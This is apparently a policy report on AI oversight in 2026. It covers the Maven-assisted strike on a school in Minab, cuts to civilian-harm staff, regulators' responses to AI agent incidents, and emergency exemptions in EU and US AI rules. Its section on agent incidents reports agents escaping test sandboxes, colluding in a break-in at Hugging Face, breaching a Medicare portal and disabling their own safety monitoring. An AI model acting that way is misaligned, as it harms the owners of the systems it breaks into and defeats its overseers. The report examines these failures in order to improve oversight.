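No public finding shows that AI chose the school, but the newest evidence, which Torpey reported in September, indicates that Maven contributed to the mistake. According to Bloomberg's sources, the site went into Maven with other candidates, already labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and came out as a recommended target for the first day. The label was outdated, but the software apparently did not find the building or decide that it was military.

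In March, officials had told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime", as Klare notes. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described too much trust in AI as one of several failures. These accounts overlap, because misplaced trust in software is also a human error. Both come from unnamed officials, and the Pentagon has not published the evidence.

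Some users expected Maven to flag stale records and contradictions in the intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Some officers apparently thought the software was checking data that the company thought the government was checking.

After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies. This suggests an automatic check was feasible but nobody had made it a priority before the war. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features in AI tools and so don't get them.

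### The overseers before the war

In 2022 the Pentagon set up the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, after a drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine relatives. According to ProPublica, specialists joined the regional commands and helped plan operations. They mapped where civilians lived and worked, updated the no-strike list, and investigated reports of harm. About 200 people had been assigned to the programme, including roughly 30 at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, puts the number hired at about 166.

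Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "lethality" his priority in 2025, and the programme lost around 90% of its staff. Fewer than 20 people remained across the department, according to Torpey. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one. The Center shrank from 40 staff to nine that year and lost its civilian harm database project, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to Hegseth that he had also removed civilian harm specialists from target development teams and had reportedly overruled senior officers. They asked for a June 2025 memo in which the general then leading Central Command opposed the cuts.

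The legal and technical checks lost people too. A month after taking office, Hegseth fired the military's top lawyers, whom he has called "roadblocks". In May 2025 he ordered cuts at the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether weapons and other systems work in realistic conditions. MIT Technology Review reported that its staff would fall from 94 to about 45. In the order, Hegseth said the cuts would remove duplication and save more than $300 million a year. Nobody has shown that the office would have caught Maven's problem without the cuts, but a realistic exercise with a few deliberately outdated records is a good way to find out whether users wrongly expect software to notice them.

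A full team of ten at Central Command could have checked the opening list of 1,000 targets, but fewer than half of the targets in the campaign as a whole. This estimate assumes that a specialist needs 30 minutes to compare one target with recent images, public maps and the no-strike list. At that rate, ten people could check 1,000 targets in just over six working days, while one person would need about three months. Over the first 38 days, however, the military hit about 340 targets a day, and checking them all would have taken 21 people. The team could have checked more of the buildings in towns by skipping isolated radar stations.

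Former members of the programme say it could have made a difference in Iran. They have an interest in saying so, but their claim is plausible because the school was easy to find in public sources and updating the no-strike list was part of their job. However, the database entry for Minab stayed wrong for the more than two years that the programme existed before the cuts, and one defense official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed Center.

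### What the war itself changed

The war led Central Command to refill "a handful" of the oversight posts it had cut, according to ProPublica. But no member of the civilian harm teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched, Torpey reports.

Speed had a larger effect. Bloomberg's sources said that the administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and that its pace left less time for extra confirmation. On the first day, that pace was largely a choice, because the school was a fixed building and the United States and Israel decided when the war would start. If planners lacked time to check 1,000 targets, they could have delayed the attack or begun with fewer. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping the optional vetting would be unthinkable for the first day of a new campaign, though it is unclear whether Central Command did this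 vetting for Minab. Time pressure is a better reason for checking less later in a war, when a missile launcher may move within minutes.

Commanders may also have valued speed too highly. Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had confused the number of strikes with military success. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet the war was still going on in late November.

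Investigations of civilian harm after strikes nearly stopped. In May, Cooper said he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties from 13,629 munitions, The Intercept reported. The British monitoring group Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents. Some of these may be wrong or involve Israeli strikes, but one investigation is still too few. Lewis considers this the biggest danger, because a military that doesn't examine the results can't tell whether AI has made its targeting better or worse. YouTube's unreviewed removals in 2020 were a milder version of the problem, since uploaders could appeal.

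Maven's quick damage reports help a commander decide whether to attack a site again, but they don't show who was inside. Finding that out takes witnesses, hospital records and time, and the war made all of them harder to get. The internet blackout in Iran and the government's use of the school strike for propaganda also complicated independent reporting.

### Nine months without a published report

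Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, according to Bloomberg's sources. The military opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. It had also delayed an intelligence review of the attack, according to a CNN report covered in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March what part Maven had played, and the Pentagon gave no public answer, citing the investigation. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported another request from Congress in July.

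Officials told Bloomberg that by September the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), which relays another Bloomberg story. The elections took place on 3 November, and O'Connor found the report still unreleased on 26 November.

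A country at war has good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a full report could reveal how its military finds targets and which databases have gaps. But the Pentagon could withhold those details and still confirm whose missile it was. It admitted within three weeks that the Kabul strike of August 2021 had killed civilians. An election date is not a military reason for delay. The continuing war made secrecy easier to defend, but officials seem to have maintained it for longer than security required.

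The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran wrote to Washington three times without a reply, according to Shalev. In September the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, as Jeyaretnam (2026) also reported in *U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says*. It concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". It did so without the Pentagon's cooperation, so the unreleased report could still change our understanding of what the planners knew.

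Two defense officials told The Intercept that the remaining staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center were barred from investigating major incidents such as Minab. The department's inspector general still provided some internal oversight, reporting in May that the civilian harm programme had become largely "inactive" and that the military could not adequately protect civilians or track harm to them.

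The Pentagon began putting pressure on Anthropic, one of its suppliers, just before the war. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company's product a supply chain risk. Crootof argues that the label was meant to punish the company and deter others from objecting. The dispute did not concern the school or Maven's target lists, but it could make other suppliers slower to warn the military about their products' limits, which outsiders rarely know about.

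### How much blame belongs to AI

Feldstein and others fear that AI proposes targets faster than people can check them. Nilza Amaral, a researcher at Chatham House, warned that approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias. The officers' account of Gaza fits this fear well. By their description, the software itself produced the names, the names contained errors, and people spent too little time on each one to find the mistakes.

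The Minab case fits less well. Crootof blames the Pentagon's target-selection process and its earlier removal of safeguards. American forces made similar mistakes without this kind of AI, including the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that killed 42 people. Crootof also cites research that traced half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. People created the wrong label in Minab and failed to correct it for years, and a planner working from a paper list could have made the same mistake.

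AI may still have contributed to the Minab error. A slower process might have given someone time to look at the building again, and officers might have looked harder if they had not expected Maven to do it. AI can also generate a false target. In a separate case, a special operations analyst used a chatbot that falsely reported nuclear weapon components on a Chinese-flagged ship bound for Iran, and the military nearly boarded the ship. A better database would have prevented the Minab error, but it would not necessarily stop a chatbot from fabricating information.

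Based on the public evidence, the old data and the missing checks explain more of the Minab strike than AI does. AI probably contributed by making a very large opening attack easier to plan and by giving some officers false confidence in the list.

### Would more checks have slowed commanders?

Critics of the civilian harm programme argued that the laws of war and the military's targeting rules already protect civilians. They said extra oversight "could have a chilling effect" on commanders who need to adapt quickly. This concern is reasonable for moving targets, because if a launcher is about to fire at a city, a half-hour review could also lead to civilian deaths.

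The argument is much weaker for a building that had stood in the same place for years. It could also work against the Pentagon, because existing law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. After the first findings on Minab, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* called for reform and quoted the organisation's Washington director, Sarah Yager, who said the attack "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". The critics may be right that no new legal standard was necessary, but somebody still has to look up the building, and the programme had paid people to do so.

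There is some evidence that care and effectiveness go together. Crootof cites findings that special operations missions in Afghanistan succeeded more often as they harmed fewer civilians. That doesn't prove that the extra care caused the success, since better intelligence would both reduce civilian harm and help missions succeed. Still, avoiding misidentification helps commanders too, because a missile that hits a school does not hit a military target.

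Software could reduce the delay. The Civilian Protection Center developed an AI assistant that cut the time needed for assessments of the civilian environment by 97% in an Army exercise, according to The Intercept. The same reduction would shorten the earlier 30-minute check to less than a minute, and one person could check 1,000 targets in two working days. But the reported result does not show how many schools the assistant would find. It would have helped at Minab only if it had used a source such as Google Maps, which was more current than the military's own database, and if someone had then read the warning.

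## Regulators during the AI agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI systems broke into other organisations' computers, and few people could see it happening. After the strike on Minab, outsiders could at least see that a missile had hit a school. The best-documented victim of the break-ins, an Australian government agency, learned of its breach from an e-mail 83 days later. This emergency came from AI itself. Unlike the pandemic, it didn't send overseers home, but it showed how little they had known about what AI companies' own systems were doing.

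### What the agents did

In July, AI agents (systems that act on their own) built by OpenAI escaped the environments meant to contain them during cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. A recent Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations that summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.

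OpenAI went on to publish more cases. There were 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A few days later, the company described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

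Many of these agents were not products for sale. The Hugging Face agents were being tested, and the one that reached the Australian agency was an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. This difference matters legally because much AI regulation applies only once a company puts a system on the market, though it matters much less to someone whose server an agent has entered.

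### How the news reached Canberra

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. In November the government released almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them by date.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into a Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
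| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the e-mail | 84 |
| 14 September | They start to check the flaw and strengthen the portal's security | 87 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 92 |

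OpenAI took up to 54 of the 92 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to report it, and the government took the remaining nine.

The first delay is the easiest to understand, because OpenAI had so many runs to check. It found the breach by looking back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Checking even one billion runs at a minute each would keep more than 9,000 people busy for a year, so software has to pick out the few that people read. The released documents contain no sign that anyone at OpenAI noticed this run in June. The company had the records, but they were no use to an overseer until somebody searched them.

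OpenAI's 29-day delay in reporting is harder to excuse. It was about twice the EU AI Act's 15-day limit for serious incidents, which is a reasonable comparison even though the limit isn't in force yet and wouldn't have covered an Australian portal. OpenAI then wrote to an address for security tips from the public, where nobody read the e-mail for almost 36 hours. In its defence, the company offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and said it had found no sign that the agent had read patients' records or personal information. It may have wanted to be sure of that before reporting, but Services Australia could have started to fix the flaw without knowing exactly what the agent had read.

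The government's nine days look worse than they were, since technical staff were already working on the portal by the fourth day. However, the last people to hear were those with reason to ask whether the agent had tried other agencies. This mattered because three other government systems were potentially compromised, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). By 24 September the breach was public, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had described it in a speech to the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late disclosure. His government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

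### Investigators in Brussels, Washington and California

The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, a date that legislators had fixed in advance and that happened to fall within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the office had judged OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient and had sent both companies formal requests for information. A year earlier, it could only have asked them to answer voluntarily. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

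American authorities relied on older powers. In mid-October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the Hugging Face attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

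| Overseer | Formal step | Time since the July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Subpoenas, confirmed in mid-October | About three months at most |
| European Commission | Requests for information, reported on 14 October | About three months at most |
| California | Lawsuit, filed on 16 November | About four months |
| European Commission | Formal investigations, possible in December or January | Five to six months |

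The last row comes from a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Several months is slow for preventing a repeat, since an AI company can start thousands of new agents in an afternoon, though it is not slow for a legal case, which needs evidence that will stand up in court. None of these steps would by itself let an overseer detect the next break-in while it was happening.

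The Commission may also lack authority over what went wrong. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act reaches, and that some argue its research exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped. If they are right, the AI Office can supervise the models that companies sell but not the experiments that produced this emergency. The exemption seems hard to apply to an agent that has left its test environment and entered someone else's server, but nobody has tested this in court.

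### The American testing centre

The US Commerce Department has a unit whose job is to examine such models. The department created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The last change followed the president's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, recalls that at the first renaming Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations".

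The American centre is small, with about 30 employees, judging by two reports. Its British counterpart has roughly 100, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and more than three times the American staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The American centre has about $15 million this year, made up of its annual $10 million and the half of a two-year, $10 million loan that it can spend.

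The centre's workload grew in the months before the break-in. In May it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). If each of the five companies released a major model every three months, the centre would have to test 20 a year, or one about every two and a half weeks, while also evaluating foreign models. Thirty people might manage that, but they would have little time left to investigate a break-in.

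In June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports while they put the president's new executive order on AI into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre therefore stopped publishing its test results because of a decision made before the July break-in, not because of staff numbers.

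The turnover of directors also began before the emergency. According to Transformer, the White House removed Collin Burns in April partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The Hugging Face attack happened the same month, but no evidence connects the two events.

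The incidents may have sped up the centre's move towards the White House. In October the administration planned to have three senior officials from the centre, which had about 30 staff, report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. A Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited the two White House officials to help manage the centre, which would date the idea to about April, before the agents' first break-ins.

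The White House's explanation has some merit, because technical staff are of limited use if decision-makers ignore them. Some people also argue that the move could bring the centre more prominence and money, the Associated Press reported. Critics fear that officials will soften the centre's findings to suit the industry. Publishing the test reports again would answer much of that criticism, because outsiders could compare the findings with what the White House did about them. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, but said that the president had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

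### Britain and the EU by comparison

Britain's AI Security Institute can't give companies orders either, but they respond to its findings. Its testers recently got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. According to The Star, they share such results with companies so that the companies can fix the problems. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their leading models this summer list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre, according to Transformer. This is imperfect evidence, since the American centre may have reported problems privately. The British institute also works with the country's national cybersecurity centre, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, so its warnings can quickly reach people who can act on them.

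The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers but fewer specialists. In a written answer that Agence Europe reported before the powers took effect, the Commission said that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. That number had hardly changed by July, so the office gained its new powers with about as many of the staff best able to judge the companies' answers as before. Recruitment was a problem well before the agent incidents. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described unfilled leadership posts and salaries far below what AI companies pay.

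More staff at any of these offices would probably not have uncovered the Medicare breach in June, because all three mainly examine models that companies choose or are required to show them, and this agent was working inside OpenAI. Extra staff could have helped afterwards by reading the companies' replies, checking their claims against company logs and asking what else the agents had done.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

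The US government had already shown that it could act much faster. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the company's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

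On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the department then lifted the controls and that access began to return on 1 July. Fable 5 was therefore offline for 19 days.

The order followed a warning from another company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, which could give users access to powerful hacking abilities. The company was Amazon, which took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). An unnamed senior administration official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

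*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two legal grounds for these controls. One provision lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence if its product might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

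Both grounds depend on treating a conversation with a model as an export. But the department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have it. And the second provision concerns particular countries, while the letter covered foreigners from all countries.

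The government's best reply is that a foreign competitor can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, so access gradually gives the technology away. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, however, that the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the US the version of a program that runs on a computer as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. The essay calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein found the legal backing plausible but the facts unclear. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

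It is also unclear how much the government's own testers contributed. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on a risk evaluation and that such evaluations were the testing centre's job, Sagalow reported. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, but the results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers. Both accounts could be true, since officials can receive an evaluation and then decide for other reasons. The centre had stopped publishing its reports, so outsiders couldn't check. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

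The suspension is the best evidence that the US government can stop a deployed AI system quickly. But it became a complete shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, and a company that could might have kept serving Americans. American organisations that defend critical infrastructure also lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, though they were the first to regain it. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

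Export controls were also the wrong tool for the agent incidents. On 19 June, a week into the suspension, OpenAI's internal agent broke into a foreign government's Medicare portal unnoticed. The controls restricted who could use another company's products, and the break-in did not require any foreigner to have access to a model.

### Did the crisis strengthen oversight?

The incidents arguably strengthened oversight. Within six months of the Medicare breach, the AI Office had used its new powers for the first time, American authorities had opened cases under older laws, and Australia had promised legislation. Companies also became more cautious. On the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5, another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". The Atlantic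 Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), however, concludes that the government can suspend developers' main products with little warning.

Regulators mostly became more willing to use existing powers. The EU's powers would have taken effect on 2 August even without the incidents, and neither the FTC nor California needed a new law. The controls on Fable 5 stretched the department's authority, but they came before the Hugging Face attack, and a court may overturn them.

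The White House accord of 29 September is a more direct response. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start a month before they have common standards to audit against. A month's gap is tolerable because the auditors can use it to learn how each company works. A bigger weakness is that the accord is voluntary, and as of November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. If an auditor found that a company's monitoring had missed thousands of suspicious runs, an official would still need to read the finding and have the power to act on it.

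Money for such officials has been slow to come. In July, before most of the incidents were public, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted to Transformer that a frightening event might create sudden interest in "beefing up" the testing centre. A House bill would give the centre a firm legal basis and up to $20 million a year, a third more than it has now. A more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million, slightly more than Britain spends. OpenAI has also asked for more money for the centre. Kessler's export control bureau has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. That increase alone is about 12 times the centre's annual funding, although most of the bureau's work has nothing to do with AI models.

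By 4 December members of Congress had also proposed three major bills to regulate advanced AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most access to AI companies by placing evaluators inside them, where they might notice a run like the one on 19 June. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until the middle of 2028. The department would need much of that time to hire the evaluators, and it would have to compete for them with the AI companies.

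## Emergency exemptions in AI rules

Existing rules in the EU and the US let officials skip some checks on AI in urgent situations. One argument for these exemptions is that people under pressure may otherwise break the rules, as Britain's health department did when it launched Test and Trace without the required privacy assessment. How much oversight remains depends on who can use the exemption, how soon someone must review the decision afterwards, and what happens if the reviewer rejects it.

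### Skipping a check or doing it later

Emergency exemptions have two basic designs. Under a skip exemption, an official decides that the need is urgent, and the system goes into use without the usual check. Under an act-first exemption, people can start using the system at once, but they have to ask for approval soon afterwards and stop if they don't get it.

An exemption that lets an agency act first and seek approval later is usually better than one that waives approval entirely, because someone else eventually reviews the decision. It works best when a refusal can undo most of the harm. If approval is refused, police can delete a face match, but they can't undo an arrest based on it. Reviewers also face more pressure to approve a system that is already in use, since people may depend on it by then.

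### High-risk systems in the EU

A developer must complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system, to show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements, such as those for data, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, developers do this assessment themselves.

Article 46 lets a national market surveillance authority allow a specific system into use before its assessment is finished. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 46*, the authority must have exceptional reasons of public security or need to protect life and health, the environment or key infrastructure. The permission covers one country for a limited period, and the developer must still finish the assessment "without undue delay".

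The EU AI Act's emergency exemption saves less work than it seems to, because a national authority may give permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements. Its own staff therefore need to examine the system quickly. The authority must also tell the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If none of them objects, the permission stands.

Article 46 also lets police and civil protection authorities start using a system without permission in an urgent case involving public security or an imminent threat to life, provided they request permission during or after its use. If permission is refused, they must stop immediately and discard the results. Suppose a flood overwhelms a region's emergency line, and the civil protection agency starts using software that ranks calls by urgency, a use the Act classes as high-risk. If permission is refused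 a week later, deleting the rankings won't help a caller whom the software wrongly ranked last.

### Police facial recognition

Article 5 of the Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions: searching for missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an urgent case, police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

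Article 26(10) covers searches of recorded footage. Police looking for a particular suspect or convicted person must ask for approval beforehand or within 48 hours, whether or not there is an emergency. They don't need approval to make a first identification of a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. If approval is refused, they must stop the search and delete the personal data connected with it.

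Both time limits apply to the police, and neither article sets a deadline for the judge. Suppose police start scanning a railway station at noon on Monday and send their request at noon on Tuesday. If a busy judge doesn't refuse it until noon on Friday, the cameras will have run for four days. At 20,000 passengers a day, police will have scanned 80,000 faces without approval, even though they met their deadline.

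### Which EU provisions apply now

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed part of the Act, including the 48-hour rule for recorded footage, which now takes effect on 2 December 2027. Until then, police must follow national law and data protection law. The Omnibus did not change the rules on live facial recognition, which have applied since 2 February 2025.

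The Omnibus did not postpone Article 46, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the main duties it would relax don't apply yet, so nobody has much reason to use it for now.

A different provision could let more systems avoid the conformity assessment. High-risk systems already in use before the rules take effect will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A city that first installs such a system during an emergency in November 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years without an assessment, and would not have to show that the situation was urgent.

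The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion is permanent, so a government can rely on it without an emergency and does not have to make a request or a report under the Act. For example, an army's targeting aid is outside the Act in peacetime as well as in war. If the police use the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use.

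### Waivers in American civilian agencies

The main American rules for civilian agencies' use of AI are in a White House budget office memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21. It requires minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which could significantly affect the public. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, these practices include testing before use, continuing monitoring and human oversight, and agencies had a year to document that they followed them. An agency that can't adequately reduce a system's risks must stop using it.

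An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these practices for a particular system only after concluding in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Either an emergency or an ordinary staffing problem could meet that test. The agency must keep a central record of its waivers, report them to the budget office and publish them, according to the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. It is unclear how many waivers agencies have granted.

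Publishing waivers is a strength because outsiders can at least ask why an agency dropped a check. Letting the chief AI officer decide whether to waive a test is a weakness, because M-25-21 makes that officer responsible for promoting AI in the agency as well as managing its risks. The officer may therefore be under pressure to get the system running.

M-25-21 doesn't seem to have changed in 2026. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) still treated it as current guidance. M-25-21 doesn't cover AI in national security systems, so NSPM-11 ordered a separate policy for those systems within 90 days. That policy should match M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate".

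### The waiver for autonomous weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets rules for autonomous weapons. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. Before a weapon enters service, the officials must confirm that it worked in realistic tests, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that someone will watch for changes in its surroundings or data that could make it fail.

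The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive sets no time limit on the waiver and requires no review afterwards, so this is a skip exemption. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls it a loophole. The missing end date supports that description, but the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply. The waiver removes the check by senior officials that others have done this work, and those officials may be the people best placed to refuse approval.

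There seems to be no public record of the waiver being used. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said the department had not yet required any weapon to go through the review. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that this could mean nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review, or that such weapons had received waivers.

The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The requirement will also apply to any directive that replaces this one. But the weapon may already be in use by the time the committees read the notice, and the provision gives them no power to cancel the waiver. They also don't have to publish the notice, which can have a classified annex.

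NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline for the update passed in early September, and no new version seems to be public.

NSPM-11 places stricter limits on its exceptions. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policy, but allows exceptions for needs such as "operational imperatives". The head of the agency must report an exception to the White House in writing within 30 days. The exception can last no more than a year, whereas a waiver that lets an autonomous weapon skip review has no time limit.

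Many military AI systems need no waiver because the senior review doesn't cover them. The directive treats a weapon system as semi-autonomous if its software finds and ranks targets but a person selects which ones to attack. Under that definition, the Pentagon could use Maven in Iran without a senior review or a waiver. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would subject more AI to review and probably lead to more waiver requests in wartime.

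The administration has also been removing suppliers' own restrictions, which might have provided another limit. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NSPM-11 also bars companies from having the ability to block or disable an AI system that troops depend on. A military can reasonably want this, but it leaves fewer people outside the Pentagon who could stop a weapon that had skipped its review.

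### The exemptions compared

| Provision | Who decides | Trigger | Time limit | Record | If approval is later refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 46, ordinary route | Market surveillance authority, before use | Exceptional reasons, such as public security or health | A "limited period" while the developer finishes the assessment | Notice to the Commission and member states | Authority withdraws permission if the Commission finds it unjustified |
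| AI Act, Article 46, urgent route | Police or civil protection start; the same authority decides | Urgent public security need or imminent threat to life | Request "without undue delay" | Notice to the Commission and member states if granted | Stop at once and discard results |
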